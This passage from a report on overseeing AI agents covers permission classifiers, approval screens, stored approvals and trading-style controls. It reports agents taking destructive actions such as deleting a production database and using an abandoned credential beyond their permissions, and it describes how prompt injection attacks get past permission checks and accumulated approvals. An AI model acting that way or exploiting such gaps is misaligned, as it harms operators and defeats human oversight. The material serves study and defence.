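Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but Anthropic measured it on 52 cases picked from real sessions because something had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The rate corresponds to roughly nine misses, with a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. An operator can't tell from either the 17% or the 81% what share of dangerous actions auto mode would miss in their own company, but a company whose agents often choose among similar-looking targets should expect a rate closer to 81%.

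The independent test is also limited, because its tasks are artificial and it used only one model. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode has also changed since April, as Anthropic has given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. This was partly a response to attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that Apollo had kept back and the earlier version had missed. The cases from Ji and colleagues would be a good test of whether it also handles ambiguous requests better now.

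Across all the tasks, auto mode made little difference. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission check.

According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised a deletion or an infrastructure change as dangerous but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each version did more harm than good.

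In a separate test of prompt injection commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded, or about one in 1,100. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier, the result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it first appears.

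Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the damage in each. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so people who kept approving by hand may have been doing riskier work, or the safety systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

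Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave it running for hours. It also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason for an outside group to repeat the experiment with human testers and count false alarms. Despite its headline, Anthropic still recommended in August that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The March post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, which the experiment suggests few people do.

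### Showing the approver what the workflow adds up to

Perhaps people make poor approval decisions because the prompts leave out information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a case much like the complaints agent's email. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report is forbidden.

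The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned 20 to each of four versions of the approval screen, and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
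| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version describes what the pending action would do, given the earlier ones. For the invoices, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The description links to the recorded steps behind it, and the reviewer decides whether the user's restriction forbids the result.

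Most of the improvement came from adding information, and it is uncertain whether the arrangement also helps. After adjustment for differences among people and scenarios, the last screen led to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how those steps connect.

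Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The two studies used different people and different requests, and half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason for suspicion. None of them had to make more than a dozen decisions after practice, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to dominate when violations are rare. An approver who reads carefully and takes 33 seconds per decision could handle about 109 requests in an hour without a break, far fewer than an agent can make.

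The consequence statement requires a monitor, software that tracks which files came from which sources. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately from the volunteers, letting it block violations by itself. Two small open models carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 attacked runs without the monitor and in 13 with it. Completed harmless runs fell from 214 of 240 to 206. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps' cumulative effects. This is direct experimental evidence for keeping a history, though the cases were scripted and the result assumes a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of harmless runs finished.

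They propose that the software block clear violations and send a person only the cases it can't settle, with a note of what evidence is missing. That would keep the number of prompts low, but they haven't tested it with people.

### Old approvals that still authorise new actions

Users often respond to repeated prompts by choosing "don't ask again". The approval then outlasts the task that justified it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this leftover approval "residual authority" in *When Consent Outlives Context*. They examined eight coding agents and found four that turn an approval into a reusable rule. The rules differ in how closely a later action must match the approved one.

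The experiment built up approvals over a series of harmless tasks, then checked new actions that would normally need permission. The last column gives the share of those actions that the agent could now take without asking.

| Agent | What a later action has to match | Newly allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100%, already reached after one task |
| Gemini CLI | The main command, whatever its details | 84% |
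| Codex | The beginning of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

In this test, an operator who approved one use of a tool in Goose had therefore approved all later uses of it. Each approval may have been sensible, but nobody had decided that all of them together were sensible.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 508 prompt injection cases with six models. With no stored approvals, no attack succeeded. After 64 harmless tasks under the broadest matching, between 11.4% and 35.1% succeeded against four of the models. Almost none succeeded against the other two, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action. Attacks succeeded more often as approvals accumulated because the permission system stopped requesting approval for harmful actions, while the models in general didn't attempt them more often. In 55 further cases with three working products,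 stored approvals raised the success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average.

When stored approvals were narrowed to the exact resource, such as one file or one recipient, the attack success rate against the four vulnerable models fell to between 1.2% and 3.9%. It didn't reach zero because the same action can have a different effect later. Suppose a supervisor lets the complaints agent send "the weekly report" to the courier without asking again. If a report next month includes customers' addresses, the request will still look identical to the approved one.

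Tying each approval to the current task brought the rate to zero for every model, but it requires asking again in each new task. The experiment counted an attack as stopped if it triggered a new approval prompt, with no person there to answer it. If users approved those prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers did, most of the attacks would have gone ahead. Task-bound approval therefore works best when it adds few prompts, or when software can answer some of them. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest that an approval last until something relevant to it changes, and that the new prompt show the change. They leave open how a system would identify which changes are relevant.

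### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's usage data give some idea of how much work agents now do between human decisions. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent making one call every two seconds would make 22 calls in 45 seconds and 1,350 in 45 minutes.

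The Decoder notes that the increase was steady across model releases. That suggests the software improved and users also trusted it more or gave it harder tasks. These figures predate auto mode, which Anthropic designed to allow longer unattended work, so current figures are probably higher.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. In a summary of the study, jc-aiwiki reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of vetting each step. That can be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption comes after the agent has started acting, so it offers little protection against a deletion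 that takes nine seconds.

Inside Anthropic, by contrast, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The better results suggest that the agent probably needed less help, but people may also have been watching less closely.

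Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS was using, reports that its own similar classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it judges, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use it. The 4% includes correct blocks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate.

For agents more generally, Cosmic, citing Anthropic's study, reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The person involved may have done no more than click through prompts, which matters for any legal duty of human oversight.

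Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so asking a person about those alone would mean far fewer prompts. That figure is an average over many kinds of agent, and a database agent's share could be far higher. Even at 0.8%, an agent that made 7,200 calls in a four-hour session would make about 58 irreversible ones. If one person had to approve them all, she would see the last few after more than 50 prompts, the point at which Anthropic's testers were blocking about one dangerous command in twenty.

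## The record of automated trading

Well before language models could use tools, securities firms were letting software commit their money faster than people could react. The record of this trading includes losses, official investigations and rules that bind a whole industry. Trading programs mostly follow fixed instructions, so the record offers little evidence of how agents behave, but it is good evidence of what happens to an organisation's controls when software acts at machine speed.

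### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the router's failure. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

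1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which from then on had no way to stop.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
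3. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg. Given an order for 1,000 shares in lots of 100, a working router would send ten child orders and stop, but this one kept sending.
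5. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran Power Peg too.
6. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

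Each child order was an ordinary order from an authorised system. Knight capped how far an individual order's price could stray from the market, but the cap didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The fault lay in the series of orders. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a control the SEC names, would have exposed the fault. That comparison is a sequence policy with a running count, much like the refund budget.

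Knight had also set a limit that could have worked, a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, at about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

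The attempted fix shows why an operator should decide in advance when to disconnect a system. Knight had no procedure for this, and its staff tried to repair the router without first stopping it. Some strategies of one Knight trading group shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but the company hadn't applied automatic shutdown to the router.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

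Knight's losses came from one firm's faulty program. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, although the main programs involved were doing roughly what their owners had told them to do. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the findings of staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The final report's executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints, describes a feedback loop:

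1. In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.
2. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that finished the job.
3. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
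4. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

The program's speed limit depended on trading volume, which other firms' programs could push up. If other firms traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute was to sell about 900. If those same contracts changed hands three times, the volume became 30,000 and the target rose to 2,700, although no new buyer had arrived.

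An aggregate limit at the fund company wouldn't have helped, because the company intended to sell all 75,000 contracts. No single firm could detect the loop from its own orders. The exchange could detect the falling price, and its system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover.

Agents at different companies could form a similar loop. If the complaints agent and the courier's agent answer every message from each other, each company's log shows an agent replying promptly to the messages it receives.

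### Checks before an order leaves the broker

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through it under the broker's identifier. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject three kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
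- orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either one by one or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer can't relax its own limit, however good its reason. For an agent, this corresponds to an enforcement point whose settings the agent can't change.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) say that "chase and cancel" doesn't meet the requirement to "reject" an order. In this practice, a broker sends the order to the exchange and immediately sends a cancellation, but the order may trade before the cancellation arrives. The same objection applies to a monitor that pauses an agent just after a suspect action has taken effect.

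The staff also allow a broker to raise a limit that has blocked an order, if the circumstances justify it and the broker records why. So a false alarm delays the trade and may make the customer miss a good price, but doesn't block the trade permanently. A broker connected to several exchanges may also split the total limit among them. This avoids the problem of keeping a single shared count, which MasuGate addresses for agents' budgets. But a customer can then reach its limit on one exchange while it has plenty of room left on another.

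### A series in which every order passes

Suppose a broker limits a customer to $100,000 per order and, as in an example from the SEC's staff, $5 million in total. If a fault makes the customer's program send the same $80,000 order 100 times a second, each order is still within the per-order limit.

The aggregate control works like the monthly refund budget and blocks any order that would take the running total past $5 million. After 62 orders, about six-tenths of a second into the series, the total is $4,960,000. The 63rd would bring it to $5,040,000, so the control blocks it and every later order of that size.

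The table compares this with other controls, each acting alone. The last two anticipate European rules, and their settings are illustrative.

| Control | Time until the series stops | Orders sent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit of $100,000 an order | It doesn't stop | 6,000 in the first minute | $480 million in the first minute |
| Total limit of $5 million | 0.62 seconds | 62 | $4.96 million |
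| Automatic stop after 50 repetitions | 0.5 seconds | 50 | $4 million |
| Alert after 5 seconds, and a person who stops the program 55 seconds later | 60 seconds | 6,000 | $480 million |

Even if a person responds well, recognising a fault and shutting the program down within a minute, the customer will already have sent nearly a hundred times its limit. The aggregate control works without detecting a fault. It would stop a sound program at the same point, so the broker has to set the control at an amount that ordinary business seldom reaches and that the broker can afford to lose.

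### Throttles, alerts and the kill switch in European rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific than the American rule. An investment firm must set limits on the number of instruments, orders and markets involved before it starts using a trading algorithm. After that, several controls apply at different times.

Before each order, the firm's system checks price, value and volume, and caps the number of messages it sends. A throttle counts how often a strategy has been applied. When the count reaches a set number, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. This is stronger than an ordinary rate limit, which would only slow a faulty program down. An operator could give the complaints agent a throttle of, say, 30 refunds, so that it stops until a supervisor has looked at those refunds and restarted it.

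During trading, the trader in charge and a separate risk team watch the activity in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so alerts can back up the automatic limits but couldn't replace them.

In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market at once. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". It doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used it after ten minutes, the firm would still have held the unwanted shares it had acquired by then, but it would not have acquired more.

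Three further requirements support the kill switch. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything. It must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Every year it must also test whether its controls, including the kill switch, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A kill switch that depends on the overloaded system it is supposed to stop may fail when it is needed, as Knight's monitoring screen did when it lagged.

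The rules also require a check similar to the second technician's review that Knight lacked. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading system before it is made, and the firm must record who made a software change and who approved it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling orders or trades. Venues must also limit how many orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders themselves. These controls allow a venue to cut off a firm that has lost control of its own systems.

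### Whether the controls work

Trading halts have the most dramatic evidence in their favour, since the Flash Crash turned around after a five-second pause. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause. US exchanges have since added circuit breakers for single stocks and "limit up-limit down" bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent price. These react to prices, so they are poorly suited to a fault that spreads its damage across many stocks. Knight was trading in 154 stocks, but only 37 of them moved by more than 10% with Knight making up over half the volume.

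The argument for pre-trade limits rests more on logic than on data. If every order has to pass through a limit and the count is right, the total can't exceed that limit. The record mostly concerns whether firms install such limits properly, and Knight's case is discouraging. Rule 15c3-5 had applied for months when Knight's router failed. The firm's compliance department had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. The department had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it didn't examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data in a live market. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

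Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had already lost $460 million, so the fine probably added little to its reasons for caution. It may have mattered more to other brokers, who now had a detailed list of what the SEC considered inadequate.

Later reviews suggest that the basic controls have become normal. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten trading firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At many, an order that breached a control couldn't leave the firm's own gateway. But some firms hadn't settled who was responsible for the controls, some compliance staff didn't understand them well, and some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls*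 (2025) later confirmed that the regulator had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

A flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022 led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to examine pre-trade controls, beginning with questionnaires to a sample of firms (ESMA, 2024). ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) concludes that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The guidance that followed is non-binding (ESMA, 2026).

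Both reviews rest largely on what firms told their regulators. The FCA read self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings, but it doesn't describe triggering a control to see whether it worked. Knight's own 2011 assessment would have looked reassuring by that method. Neither regulator counts the orders that controls blocked, or how many of those were legitimate. It is reasonable to believe that such limits prevent some losses, since the mechanism is simple and the Knight case shows how much a firm can lose without them. But the losses they prevent and the legitimate trades they block remain unmeasured, both in automated trading and for agents.

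### From orders to tool calls

An agent that makes one call every two seconds makes 1,350 calls in 45 minutes. Knight's router completed more trades than that in an average second. A single agent is therefore slow by trading standards, and alerts that would come too late on an exchange might still be useful to the agent's operator.

But a single tool call can be far more dangerous than a single order. An order specifies what to buy or sell, how many, and usually the worst acceptable price, so software can calculate the most it could cost. An aggregate limit works only when a size limit also keeps each order small. A tool call often has no comparable number, and a cap on the number of calls wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database. An operator has to find something else to count before it can apply an aggregate limit to tool calls.

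| Trading control | Where it carries over to agents | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Total limit | Refunds, purchases, computing time, numbers of deletions or outside emails | Harm that depends on what one email says or which disk the agent deletes |
| Price and size limits on each order | Payments, and numbers of records in one request | Actions with no market price or usual size to compare with |
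| Stop after a set number of repetitions | Any repeated type of call, or repeated refusals | An agent that reaches the same result in a different way each time |
| Comparing orders out with orders in | Narrow tasks, such as one refund for one approved complaint | Open requests such as "handle my inbox", where nobody has said how many actions to expect |
| Kill switch | Calls that the operator's enforcement point holds or can still refuse | Jobs already running at outside services, and sub-agents that nobody linked to the first |
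| Trading halt | A service that can freeze its own system | Tasks that cross several unrelated services |

The lack of a central venue affects the last two rows. A stock exchange can stop everyone from trading a share and can sometimes cancel trades. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices far from those shortly beforehand. No comparable body can pause email, cloud hosting and payments together, or declare that a message was never sent. A provider can do something similar within its own service, as Railway does by delaying deletions. For everything else, the operator has to build the halt at its own enforcement point.

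Trading firms' testing practices apply in part to agents. ESMA advises firms to consider testing an algorithm again after changes such as retraining its machine-learning components or replacing an outside supplier. An operator could rerun its tests whenever the provider changes its agent's language model. The results would be less conclusive, because an agent's steps vary from run to run, whereas a trading firm can replay old market data through a program that follows fixed rules. The FCA found that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on those companies for simulation testing. Most operators of agents are in that position because they rent the model.

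Knight's experience with its own staff applies most directly to software agents. The complaints agent's operator can decide today who may switch it off and what they should do about half-finished refunds, and can require them to stop the agent before they try to repair it. The operator can also rehearse the shutdown on a busy day to check whether the switch stops everything the agent has started, including an email scheduled for the next morning.

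## Laws, official guidance and surveys: what is required and what organisations have

Regulators can fine a trading firm for lacking specific controls, but no comparable rule covers companies that run software agents in general. Most official documents on agents are advice. The main binding law written for AI, the European Union's AI Act, covers only certain uses, and its most relevant duties don't start until December 2027. For now, older laws on contracts, personal data and compensation for harm determine most of what an operator owes other people.

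### NIST's principles, with a practice guide still to come

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 and opened two consultations, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). One was about the security of agents. The other was on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example systems using commercial products. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NCCoE asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and whether authorisation should adapt in real time.

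The paper received more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth (2026) published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle.

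The final product will be a practice guide with worked examples, but it will not be ready soon. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and describes a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity for teams that build and release software.

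None of this is directly binding, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work often influences what supervisors expect and what buyers write into contracts, so a bank or a government supplier may still come under pressure to follow it.

The principles are mostly about access. In Biometric Update's summary, none calls for a rule that allows or blocks an action depending on what the agent did earlier. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post from August 2026, does recognise the problem that such rules address. It warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more, as happened at PocketOS. The post's main remedies are separate identities, short-lived credentials and narrower permissions. It also mentions approved "flight plans", which would let a person agree to a series of an agent's actions at once, but it offers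 them as a way to reduce the number of prompts.

### Six cyber agencies ask for a check on every request

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners covers in more detail what an agent does after it has access. The agencies published it on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). It is for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents, with separate advice for developers and operators. The guidance is general and creates no legal duties.

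The agencies' broadest recommendation, and the one companies are most likely to ignore, is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out the complaints agent, because it handles customers' records. The agencies also suggest that an organisation first consider whether it needs the repetitive task at all.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a similar agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information, and the organisation checks its permissions once, when it starts. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the earlier permission decisions, the attacker can use the agent to reach account functions that should have needed a new check, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore want a central component to verify identity and permission for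 each request while the agent runs.

They also recommend that operators:

- require a person's approval before high-impact actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records;
- let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent;
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it;
- limit the rate at which agents use resources, and interrupt tasks that run too long;
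- define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The agencies come close to asking for sequence policies. They want explicit limits on the course of action an agent may plan for itself, alarms for unusual patterns, and automatic cuts to an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. The permission cuts could enforce the rule against emailing outside the company after reading a customer's record, if the operator made reading the record the trigger. But the complaints agent is expected to read records, so an operator who followed the agencies' wording would probably choose a more unusual trigger and miss the leak.

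Industry guidance has a simpler test for the same danger. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes advice that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote with three AWS specialists. They advise against letting any one agent combine access to sensitive data, a way to communicate outside the company and exposure to untrusted content. The complaints agent has all three, since it reads customer records, writes to couriers and reads their replies.

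Splitting the job between two agents would satisfy the wording of that advice, but the first agent could still pass a record's contents to the second. Rittenhouse and Johnson also want the enforcement point to refuse any tool call that no rule permits. They suggest two policy engines for this, one of which, Cedar, came from AWS.

### Singapore accepts that nobody can watch everything

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates digital industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them.

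*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists four areas in which organisations should act. First, they should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. Second, they should define the points at which a person has to approve. Third, they should test agents and control which services they can reach. Fourth, they should inform and train the people who use the agents.

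These measures cover access and, through the approval points, single actions. A limit on autonomy could also mean a fixed order of steps, but the ministry's summary doesn't require one. IMDA calls for meaningful human control but acknowledges, more openly than is usual in official texts, that continuous oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

### What the EU AI Act will require

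The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. Its duties on human oversight and logs apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under these duties, but the complaints agent would not.

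The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. An operator will usually be the deployer.

1. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The design also has to help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
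2. Under Article 12, the system has to record events automatically throughout its life.
3. Under Article 26, the deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

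Article 14 explicitly requires people to approve individual actions only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Sequence policies could form part of that oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require them.

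Even before 2027, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to an operator in the EU, whether or not its agent counts as high-risk. The operator must protect personal data with suitable security measures, so an email that discloses a customer's record may already break the law. If the leak is likely to put people at risk, the operator must, where feasible, notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Because the 72 hours start only then, an operator that took 54 days to notice an agent's actions, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, could still meet the deadline, although a regulator might ask why its security measures hadn't revealed the problem sooner.

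| Text | Does it bind? | Limits on access | Limits on single actions | Limits on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's design principles | No | Yes, minimal and temporary | People step in when the stakes rise | None in the published summary |
| Six cyber agencies' guidance | No | Yes, for each task | A check on each request, and approval of high-impact actions | Partly, through planned limits, alarms and rate limits |
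| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, on tools and data | Approval at defined points | Possibly, through limits on autonomy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only through general security duties | People must be able to override and stop the system | No, though the logs would record them |

### Who answers for what an agent does

Software can't own money or appear in court, so the law has to attribute its actions to someone. Suppose the complaints agent offers a customer a $400 coat for $300 to placate her. She accepts, and the company then says nobody authorised the discount.

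In the United States the company would probably have to honour the sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. A similar rule covers contracts between an electronic agent and a person. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

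The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes. If the customer types 10 coats when she means 1 and the system gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel, as long as she acts promptly and returns what she received. That right belongs to an individual dealing with someone else's program, so the company can't use it to escape an error made by its own agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) covers such errors more directly in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree whose action a system's output counts as. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known,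 that the user didn't expect it. A customer could therefore keep her coat at $300, which looks like an ordinary discount, but would have a much weaker claim to it at $4.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off outside price data, and a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Because programs had formed the contracts without anyone watching, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and believed from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. A majority found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake by the other side, and that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades.

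The programs in that case always produced the same output from the same input, but a language model doesn't. Nobody at the mail-order company wrote code that set the price of the coat. The majority's reasoning doesn't settle whether a court should look at what the employee who wrote the instructions had in mind or at what the company knew about how the agent tended to behave.

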